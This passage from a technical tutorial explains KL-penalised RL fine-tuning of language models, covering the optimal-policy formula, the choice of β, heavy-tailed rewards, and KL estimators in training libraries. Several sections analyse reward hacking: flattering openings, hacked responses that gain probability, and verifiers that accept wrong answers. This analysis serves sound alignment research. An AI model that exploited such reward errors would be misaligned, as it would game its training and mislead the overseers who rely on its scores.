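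$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Replacing the denominator with Zπ* gives

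$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) restates the same identity to show that any other policy's value is below the best possible value by β times its KL divergence from π*.

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, with these invented scores:

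| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.599 | 0.119 |
| Mediocre | 0.79 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.00002 |
| Fluent but hacked | 0.01 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.081 | 0.881 |

At β = 0.5, the good response has a weight of 0.20 × e², or 1.478. The three weights sum to 2.469, so the good response has a probability of 0.599. The average gold reward rises from 0.19 under the reference to 0.52. Lowering β to 0.1 doubles the average proxy reward from 0.72 to 1.44, but reduces the average gold reward to −0.76.

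Training settles at the optimum because every response has the same penalised reward there. At β = 0.5, the hacked response's penalised reward is 1.5 − 0.5 × ln(0.081/0.01) = 0.45, and the good and mediocre responses also get 0.45. No response is better than average, so the expected update is zero.

Real runs may stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a small GPT-2 model on a known reward, a classifier's score for positive sentiment. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by e^(r/β). After 2 million training samples, the policy's reward was still significantly below the optimal reward at the same KL, though longer training largely closed the gap. The formula therefore describes the policy that training approaches, but a short run with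 a tiny β can end far from it.

### How β limits the effect of a reward error

Z cancels when one divides the optimal probability of one response by that of another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the resulting formula for any two responses a and b:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

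A reward gap of Δ between two responses multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward one by e^(Δ/β). In the example, the good response is 20 times as likely as the hacked one under the reference model, but the proxy reward is 0.5 higher for the hacked one. At β = 0.5 the factor is 2.7, so the good response is still 7.4 times as likely. At β = 0.1 the factor is 148, and the hacked response becomes 7.4 times as likely as the good one. The two are equally likely at β = 0.5/ln 20, or about 0.17.

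GX-Chen and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in a toy problem with two high-reward regions. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1.0 but was less likely under the reference model. By the formula, the trained policy's preference should switch from one region to the other at β = 0.132. In their experiment, it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

The same arithmetic gives a rough way to choose β from the size of the errors in the reward. If a judge sometimes overrates a response by 0.1, and the team wants that error to multiply the response's odds by at most 3, β must be at least 0.1/ln 3, or about 0.09.

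The optimum depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A coefficient copied from another project means little unless the rewards are on the same scale. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference's responses, which at least puts rewards on a standard scale. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the reward separately for each prompt and leaves the KL term unchanged. For the earlier group whose scores ran from 0.69 to 0.71, the division multiplies the gaps by about 140, so the penalty on that prompt is in effect about 140 times weaker.

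### Why the penalty protects fluency

If the reference finds a text nearly impossible, the text stays improbable at the optimum unless its reward is very large. For the previous section's misspelling, which cost 11.5 nats, to become as likely as the correct spelling, its reward must be higher by 11.5β:

| β | Factor on the odds from overrating a response by 0.1 | Extra reward needed to offset the misspelling |
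|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 0.12 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | 0.012 |

At β = 0.1, ten such misspellings in one response would need 11.5 units of extra reward, more than 11 standard deviations on the scale of Ziegler and colleagues. But if the reference model opens one response in 100 with flattery, training can raise that to one in two for an extra reward of only 0.46. The penalty is therefore strong against gibberish but weak against hacks that are plausible under the reference model. At β = 0.001 it offers little protection against either, although the policy may well stay fluent if nothing in the reward favours garbled text.

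People judged only the style of the models' continuations, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text fluent, coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty and rewarded positive sentiment, the policy continued a passage of fiction with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

An accident during the same project showed that fluent output can still be very bad. A bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the policy regularised towards natural language. The labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent language, whatever the prompt.

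### The penalty as Bayesian inference

The formula for the optimal policy has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then normalises. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference policy as the prior, e^(r/β) as the likelihood, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

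Their example uses a reward that is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the likelihood equals that probability, and the optimal policy is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If the reference model writes two texts equally often, and they are inoffensive with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the optimal policy writes the safer text three times as often as the other. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the likelihood to the tenth power, as if ten independent observers had reported the same thing. This raises the odds to about 59,000 to 1. A small β therefore amounts to high confidence in the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the extreme case as treating the observation as "absolute truth".

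Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain the penalty's purpose, which is to prevent collapse onto one top-scoring response. They say that without the penalty this collapse would be optimal even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also conclude, more boldly, that RL is the wrong formal framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a divergence term, while methods that minimise a divergence work well without being equivalent to RL. Since the two descriptions have the same optimum, an engineer can accept the mathematics without deciding whether RL is the right framework.

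The more useful part is the distinction between whether the target π* is a good policy and whether training gets close to it. If π* favours hacks, as it does in the example at β = 0.1, a better optimiser makes the result worse. Reaching the target also does not require RL, since drawing from the reference and discarding unacceptable samples is another way to approximate a posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof in work on simulating RL for black-box agents.

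Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training, and that it gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

### Choosing β

The simplest choice is a fixed β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, both with normalised rewards. A fixed β keeps the objective constant, so π* does not change and the formulas above apply throughout the run. But it does not determine how far the policy drifts from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare.

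For some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β. At each update, the controller computes how far the measured KL is above or below the target, as a fraction of the target, and clips this relative error to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the clipped error.

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the measured KL is 9 and β is 0.100. The relative error is (9 − 6)/6, or 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent to 0.102. If the KL were 5.4 instead, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.099. The clip keeps one noisy measurement from causing a jump in β, but it also slows the controller, so that doubling β takes at least 35 consecutive updates.

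"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used KL targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. These targets covered whole continuations of 24 tokens, so they equal 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. At the lower rate, a 500-token answer would have a KL of 125 nats, so applying the 6-nat target to an answer of that length would impose a far tighter limit per token.

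The controller can also make a run worse. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with adaptive control and an initial β of 0.05, in which the reward began to fall midway. The policy had already moved far from its starting point, and the penalty grew until it dominated the reward. A slow controller risks this because β keeps rising while KL is above the target, even if the policy is already moving back toward the reference model. Plotting β and the unpenalised reward separately makes the problem easy to recognise.

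A sensible initial coefficient still helps. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes a search over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 with adaptive control. The researchers discarded every run that ended with a KL above 20 nats because, in their experience, larger values coincided with repetitive reward hacking.

A KL controller regulates only the policy's distance from the reference model, and the reward determines whether a policy 6 nats away writes better or is just more flattering. Teams with some gold reward, even a few hundred human comparisons, can train with several fixed values of β and use the gold reward to choose between them.

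### Wrong answers the reference already gives

If two responses have the same reward, the reward term in the log-odds formula is zero, so their odds at the optimum equal their odds under the reference model, whatever the value of β. A reward hack that scores as well as a good answer is therefore as likely, relative to that answer, as it was under the reference model.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. The task had 64 prompts, covering the digits from 2 to 9, and 100 possible responses, from "00" to "99". The verifier accepted the correct product and, by design, certain wrong strings. Before RL, the model put a probability of 0.441 on the correct answer. Its hack fraction, the probability that an accepted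 response was wrong, averaged 0.128 across prompts.

The paper's first proposition, which it presents as a known result, is that a policy at the KL-regularised optimum has the same hack fraction as the reference for every β above zero. Suppose the reference answers 6 × 7 with "42" 40 percent of the time and with "43" 5 percent of the time, and the verifier accepts both. The optimum multiplies both probabilities by e^(1/β)/Z, so the ratio stays at 8 to 1. As β shrinks towards zero, the rejected answers disappear, and the probabilities approach 89 percent for "42" and 11 percent for "43". RL at its optimum therefore removes the answers the verifier rejects without changing the proportions among those it accepts.

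Training without a KL penalty behaved differently. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts accepted the same wrong string while holding the verifier's overall error rate constant. When each wrong string was accepted on only one prompt, training reduced the hack fraction to 0.025 and raised accuracy to 0.974. When all 64 prompts accepted the same string, the hack fraction ended at 0.160 on average, with large differences between seeds, and accuracy reached only 0.840. Under GRPO with eight samples per prompt, the hack fraction rose by 0.66 with the shared string.

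This happens because all prompts share the model's weights. Training on one prompt changes a string's probability on all of them, lowering it if the string is wrong for that prompt and raising it if the string is accepted. When the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network, the number of prompts for which the string was accepted no longer mattered.

A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the filter, which lowers accuracy when ordinary training would have done better. When the verifier accepted each wrong string on only one prompt, raising β from 0 to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Most of that loss comes from the inherited hacks. Even a perfect filter would reach only about 0.87, since roughly 13 percent of accepted answers would still be wrong. The remaining loss of about 0.05 arises because a penalty this strong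 leaves some probability on answers the verifier rejects.

Where training amplifies a hack, as GRPO did with the string that the verifier accepted on every prompt, the same pull towards the reference would help. So whether the penalty helps depends on whether the reference's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would produce. Repairing the verifier can help more. In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy was 0.987 after removing the wrong string accepted on every prompt, and 0.909 after removing scattered errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

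These results come from a toy model with two-digit answers and planted errors. The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate. At the two highest rates under the Adam optimiser, training amplified even the strings that a single prompt accepted. The proposition is exact, however, and applies to free text wherever scores tie, for instance among all the essays that a judge gives its maximum of 9. When a hack scores higher than a good response, the optimum increases the hack's share. In the three-response example, that share rose from 1 percent to 8 percent even at β = 0.5.

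### Rewards with heavy tails

The formula for the optimum assumes that Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference model, is finite. Z can be infinite if very large rewards are not rare enough. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, Z is infinite at every β and there is no optimum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what can happen instead. If the reference's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward level and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the first while staying within the second. The policy behaves almost exactly like the reference but very occasionally writes a response with an enormous reward. Here is what it costs to add at least 10 points to the average reward in this way, when the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³ (heavy-tailed) or e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed):

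| Reward of the rare response | How often the policy writes it | KL if the tail is heavy | KL if the tail is light |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| At least 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain in average reward with less KL divergence by putting probability on more extreme rewards, and the divergence needed approaches zero. If those extreme rewards are errors, the policy is on average no better than the reference model, despite its very high proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, true quality grows without bound as the penalty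 weakens.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two actual reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The larger model's scores were roughly normal for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model but ambiguous for random tokens. The smaller model's scores for random tokens were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by about 0.02. None of this looks like a heavy tail, although no search can cover every sequence.

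A bounded reward removes the problem. Verifier rewards of 0 or 1 and judge scores from 0 to 9 are already bounded, but many reward models have unbounded outputs, and clipping them is an easy precaution. Training also can't reinforce the rare response until it has sampled it, which is unlikely if the reference model produces it once in a billion samples. For current language models, the theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to avoid unbounded rewards than as an explanation of the reward hacking that people observe.

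The independence assumption matters more in practice. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under optimisation, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that work probably depended on quality. A light tail alone does not guarantee that a KL penalty will work, as they show with an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among middling responses. The highest scores then go to overrated middling responses, and strong optimisation brings no improvement.

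### Diversity at the optimum

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the reference model's diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, with common settings, the optimal policy has little diversity, so a policy that loses diversity may have optimized the objective correctly.

They point out that at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 10⁴³. No judge of prose is accurate to a tenth of a point, so the policy would discard good responses because of noise.

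Correct solutions with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model, just as hacks do, so lowering the coefficient does not make a rare solution more likely relative to a common, equally rewarded one. Penalising the divergence from reference to policy instead gives a different family of optimal policies, but the probability ratio between equally rewarded responses still matches the reference model's.

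*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to prove the opposite. It argues that if the reference gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, and therefore the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The premise holds for language models and the mathematics is right, but the proof only guarantees that probabilities stay above zero. The mediocre response in the example keeps a probability of 0.00002 at β = 0.1, so users would almost never see it. The disagreement is about what counts as collapse. A large β preserves much of the reference's variety, while a small β keeps every response possible but preserves little variety in practice.

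*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term, which pushes the policy towards a single outcome. The KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and must be carefully tuned to do so. The proposed remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. The paper's explanation of mode collapse fits the formula, in which diversity disappears as β goes to zero, and is a reason not to expect more variety simply from loosening the penalty. *SAGE* (2026), reviewing RLVR research, reports that a weaker penalty can widen the range of problems a model solves in several attempts, but often destabilises training, with reward hacking or worse accuracy on a single attempt.

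GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, picks an anchor z, the response the reference finds most likely among those scoring above a threshold. It then replaces the reward of every response y above the threshold with

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The correction exactly cancels the differences in probability that the reference model assigns to responses above the threshold, so they all become equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues report gains in quality and diversity for language models and for models that design molecules.

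The method works only if every response scoring above the threshold deserves its score. In the three-response example, with a threshold of 1 and β = 0.1, it would cut the hacked response's probability from 88 percent to 50 percent, because it no longer rewards the difference between 1.0 and 1.5. At β = 0.5, though, it would raise that probability from 8 percent to 39 percent, because it cancels the effect of the response's low probability under the reference model, which was the main thing that kept it rare.

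## Computing the KL penalty so that its gradient is correct

The formula for the optimal policy describes a real run only if the training code follows the gradient of the KL penalty, and some widely used code does not. Tang and Munos traced the problem to open-source libraries and to the published pseudocode for GRPO. An estimator can give the right KL on average and still produce the wrong gradient when software differentiates it, so the KL chart can look normal and the error is easy to miss.

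### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL for a prompt is a sum over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum. Training code instead estimates KL from the responses the policy has already written, using the probabilities the policy and the reference give to each sampled token.

The usual estimators come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*. With u as the sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy, they are

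$$K_1=-\ln u,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\ln u)^2,\qquad K_3=u-1-\ln u$$

InstructGPT used K1 and DeepSeekMath used K3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). Here are all three for the three-token example from the first section, with the old probabilities as the reference and the new ones as the policy:

| Token | Reference | Policy | u | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | +0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
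| second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 1.00 | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The true KL is 0.085, so K1 and K3 are unbiased and K2 is slightly too low. K1 is noisy, and is negative for three samples in ten. K3 adds u − 1 to K1, which cancels most of the noise. The added term averages zero because the average of u over the policy's samples is the sum of the reference's probabilities, which is 1.

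K3 can be noisier than K1 when the policy almost never samples something the reference favours, because u is then occasionally enormous. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two normal distributions whose true KL is 1.134. In four trials of 10,000 samples each, K1's average was always within 0.01 of that value, while K3's ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

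Code can also compute the KL at a single position exactly by summing over the whole vocabulary. This removes the noise from sampling that token but requires both models' full distributions. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell use this idea in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. The preceding text still comes from samples, so the KL of the whole response remains an estimate.

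### In the reward or in the loss

The average of an estimator k depends on the model's weights in two ways. The weights affect the value of k for a given response, and they also affect how often the policy writes that response. By the product rule, the gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

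GRPO adds the estimator to the loss. Automatic differentiation gives only the first term, because it cannot differentiate through the random choice of tokens. PPO, as InstructGPT used it, subtracts the estimator from the reward. The code treats it as a constant, like any other reward, so only the second term appears. An unbiased estimator generally needs both terms, though one is enough for some estimators.

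For K1, the first term is zero. The reference's probabilities do not depend on the weights, so the gradient of K1 is just ∇log π, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

Putting K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average, because its gradient doesn't depend on the reference model and is just noise that averages to zero. Putting K1 in the reward instead gives the full gradient of the KL penalty.

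Differentiating K3 gives (1 − u)∇log π. The 1 averages to zero as before, which leaves

$$-\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

Using K3 in the loss penalises KL(reference ‖ policy) instead of the intended KL(policy ‖ reference). Using K3 in the reward gives the intended gradient minus the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy). K2 is a biased estimate of KL, but it has the correct gradient in the loss because its derivative is K1 × ∇log π.

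In the three-token example, this is how each version of the penalty pushes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

| Version | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gradient (K1 in reward, K2 in loss) | −0.176 | +0.098 | +0.078 |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in loss | −0.200 | +0.100 | +0.100 |
| K3 in reward | +0.024 | −0.002 | −0.022 |

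The policy gives the first token more probability than the reference model does, so a KL penalty should lower that probability. Putting K3 in the reward raises it instead. K3 is largest for the third token, which the policy already underuses, so the penalty makes that token even less likely.

### How K3 in the loss changes the optimum

Putting K3 in the loss gives a nearly correct gradient when the policy is close to the reference, but not when they are far apart. A correct penalty multiplies a sampled token's gradient by ln(π/π_ref), which keeps growing as the token's probability under the policy rises above its probability under the reference. With K3 in the loss, the multiplier is 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1. When the token is much less likely under the policy than under the reference, this multiplier can be far too negative. For a token with probability 0.5 under the reference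 and 0.001 under the policy, the correct multiplier is −6.2 and K3's is −499.

The cap matters a great deal for fluency. Take the misspelling that the reference writes once in 100,000 times, and the flattering opening that it uses once in 100. This is the extra reward each needs before the optimal policy uses it half the time, treating each as a choice between two options at β = 0.1:

| | Correct gradient | K3 in loss |
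|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Flattery | 0.46 | 0.20 |

K3 in the loss therefore loses almost all of the penalty's extra protection against gibberish.

Tang and Munos give the optimum for the reversed penalty, which is βπ_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Applied to the previous section's three responses at β = 0.5, and treating each response as a single token, it gives:

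| Response | Reference | Correct gradient | K3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.20 | 0.599 | 0.196 |
| Mediocre | 0.79 | 0.320 | 0.262 |
| Fluent but hacked | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.542 |

The average gold reward is 0.52 with the correct gradient and −0.35 with K3 in the loss. K3 in the loss can reduce the hacked response's reward by at most β, or 0.5, which still leaves it at 1.0. However, it is better at preserving the probability of common responses. At β = 0.1, the mediocre response keeps a probability of 5 percent, compared with 0.002 percent under the correct gradient. A team that cares most about variety might choose this direction of the KL, but it should not expect the formulas for the usual penalty to apply.

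### Effects on later tokens

Most code that puts KL in the loss computes it token by token, which causes a separate error. An early token affects the tokens that follow, and therefore how far the policy and the reference diverge on them. Tang and Munos show that a token-level loss leaves out this effect, so even a correct token-level gradient is only part of the gradient for the whole response.

Suppose the policy and the reference model are equally likely to open a letter with "Dear friend", but the rest of the letter then has a KL of 5 nats, compared with 1 nat after any other opening. Using "Dear friend" less often would reduce the total KL. A token-level KL loss doesn't discourage the opening, because the log-ratio there is zero. Putting k1 in the reward does discourage it, because penalties on later tokens also count against the earlier tokens that led to them.

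This also limits a result from Liu, Liu and colleagues, who prove that K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss have the same expected gradient. Their proof treats the whole response as one action. Applying K2 to each token gives the correct gradient at each position but omits each token's effect on later tokens. With K3 in the loss, the penalty at each token acts as a KL divergence from the reference to the policy, but the policy wrote the preceding text, so Tang and Munos conclude that the summed gradient is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

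Computing K3 from whole-response probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because u is then the exponential of a sum over hundreds of tokens, which makes K3 unstable. For a response that is 20 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, K3 is about 485 million, while K2 is 200. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this instability in models that do not generate text token by token, and uses K2 after comparing all three estimators on Sudoku.

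### What happened in training runs

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with a program checking the final answers. They tested K1 and K3 in both places at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They made one update per batch, so the samples were fresh. In separate runs, they used samples about ten steps old and β = 0.005.

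| Version | Fresh samples | Samples about ten steps old |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in reward | Stable | Stable |
| K1 in loss | Unstable at some values of β | Unstable |
| K3 in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Unstable |
| K3 in loss | Stable | Stable |
| No penalty | Stable | Unstable |

Putting K1 in the loss should add noise to the gradient without penalising KL on average. This noise alone destabilised Llama at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at two of the four β values, though the paper's text and figure caption differ on which two. With four updates per batch, Qwen collapsed at all four values.

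Liu, Liu and colleagues found milder effects from K1 in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters at β = 0.5, and the reward curves were nearly the same as without a penalty. But late in training, the larger model drifted further from the reference than the same model trained without a penalty. So K1 in the loss is either useless or harmful.

The choice between K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss is less clear-cut, since both trained stably. Shah and colleagues compared them after 250 steps on two sets of maths problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. K1 in the reward scored higher on every test with both models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was:

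| Model | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

The largest absolute gap was in biology, where Qwen scored 64.7 percent with K1 in the reward and 52.5 percent with K3 in the loss.

These comparisons use the same β for both versions but do not match their distance from the reference. Lower values of β gave better scores with both versions, so K1 in the reward may have scored better partly because it restrained the policy less. Shah and colleagues found that policies trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy and ended further from the reference, measured by the KL divergence from reference to policy. But K3 in the loss directly minimises the KL in that direction, so this measurement does not show which penalty was weaker overall, and they say the difference in KL does not explain the difference in scores.

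Tang and Munos compared K3 in the loss with the correct token gradient, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same maths dataset. At β = 0.001, the two methods produced similar rewards at any given KL. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of KL were nearly equal, as they are in the three-token example (0.085 and 0.092).

The choice mattered much more when the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. Putting K3 in the loss barely reduced the KL, while the correct token gradient reduced it steadily. Including the effects on later tokens reduced it faster.

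Benchmark scores in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* even slightly favour K3 in the loss. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 31.4 on maths, compared with 29.6 for K2 in the loss. K2 had kept the policy closer to the reference. Training without a penalty scored 41.4, so at a β as high as 0.5 the better penalty for maths may simply be the one that does less. (Whether to have a penalty at all on such tasks is a question for a later section.)

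A better test of the gradient keeps the estimator fixed and adds the missing term. Shah and colleagues did this by putting K3 in both the reward and the loss, at β = 0.1 for 150 steps. This scored higher than K3 in the loss alone on all five tests, including 59 percent against 44 on biology. Training was also stable, whereas it had collapsed with K3 in the reward alone. This is the best evidence that the correct gradient helps, but it comes from one model and one β.

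None of these experiments used open-ended text graded by a judge. The argument for a correct gradient is stronger for such text than the maths scores suggest, because a judge may mistakenly reward odd wording, while a checker of final answers gives little reward for it.

### Old samples and the DeepSeek-V3.2 correction

The runs with old samples used Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Large training systems often train on old samples because they generate new text while the trainer is still learning from earlier batches. Without a penalty, these runs became unstable. A penalty with a β of 0.005 was enough to stabilise them, using either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. K1 in the reward again scored higher on all five tests.

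So a penalty against the reference can help with old samples, a problem that trust regions are designed to solve. It slows the policy's overall movement, which probably keeps the policy closer to the version that generated the samples, although it doesn't measure how old they are. The KL estimate also needs correcting, because every estimator above requires samples from the current policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO applies the importance ratio to the reward term but not to the KL term.

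*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, adds the missing ratio:

$$\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\,\big(u-1-\ln u\big)$$

This fixes more than the age of the samples. The gradient of the importance ratio is the ratio times ∇log π, so by the product rule the whole expression has the gradient

$$\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\big[(u-1-\ln u)+(1-u)\big]\nabla\log\pi(y_t)=\frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\,(-\ln u)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t)$$

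The two terms in u cancel, leaving K1, the correct multiplier. The correction changes the gradient even with fresh samples, when the ratio equals 1. It has the same effect as putting K3 in both the reward and the loss for each token. For the token whose probability fell from 0.5 to 0.001, the multiplier changes from −499 to −6.2. DeepSeek's researchers give the huge weights on such tokens as a main reason for the change, saying they produced noisy updates that degraded the samples over time.

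The correction has been used in a single RL stage that combined reasoning, agent and general tasks. A model graded the general tasks against criteria written for each prompt, so the correction has been applied to text that no program can check. It is still a token-level loss and therefore omits the effects on later tokens.

Liu, Liu and colleagues propose a related fix that uses K1 as a fixed multiplier and applies the importance ratio and PPO's clipping to it. Both apply automatically when K1 is in the reward, because the penalty is then part of the advantage.

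### What to check in a training library

The first thing to check is whether the training run has a KL penalty at all. The *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library gives β, the penalty's coefficient, a default of 0 in GRPO, although one of its example recipes sets it to 0.001. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives the same default and says that the software doesn't load a reference model when β is 0.

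Next come the estimator and its placement, which are often separate settings. Shah and colleagues list the options that select K1 in the reward in three libraries:

| Library | Settings for K1 in the reward |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `--kl_estimator="k1"`, without `--use_kl_loss` |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"`, `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` |

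The *Paper Index* in TRL's documentation configures the DeepSeek-V3.2 version with `use_bias_correction_kl=True` and a β above 0. In any library, gradients must flow through the importance ratio, because the cancellation above doesn't happen if the code treats the ratio as a constant.

Passing the arguments in the wrong order is also an easy mistake to miss. PyTorch's documentation for its K3 function warns that the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the model whose probabilities are passed as `log_prob`. If the arguments are swapped, the function still returns a plausible positive number.

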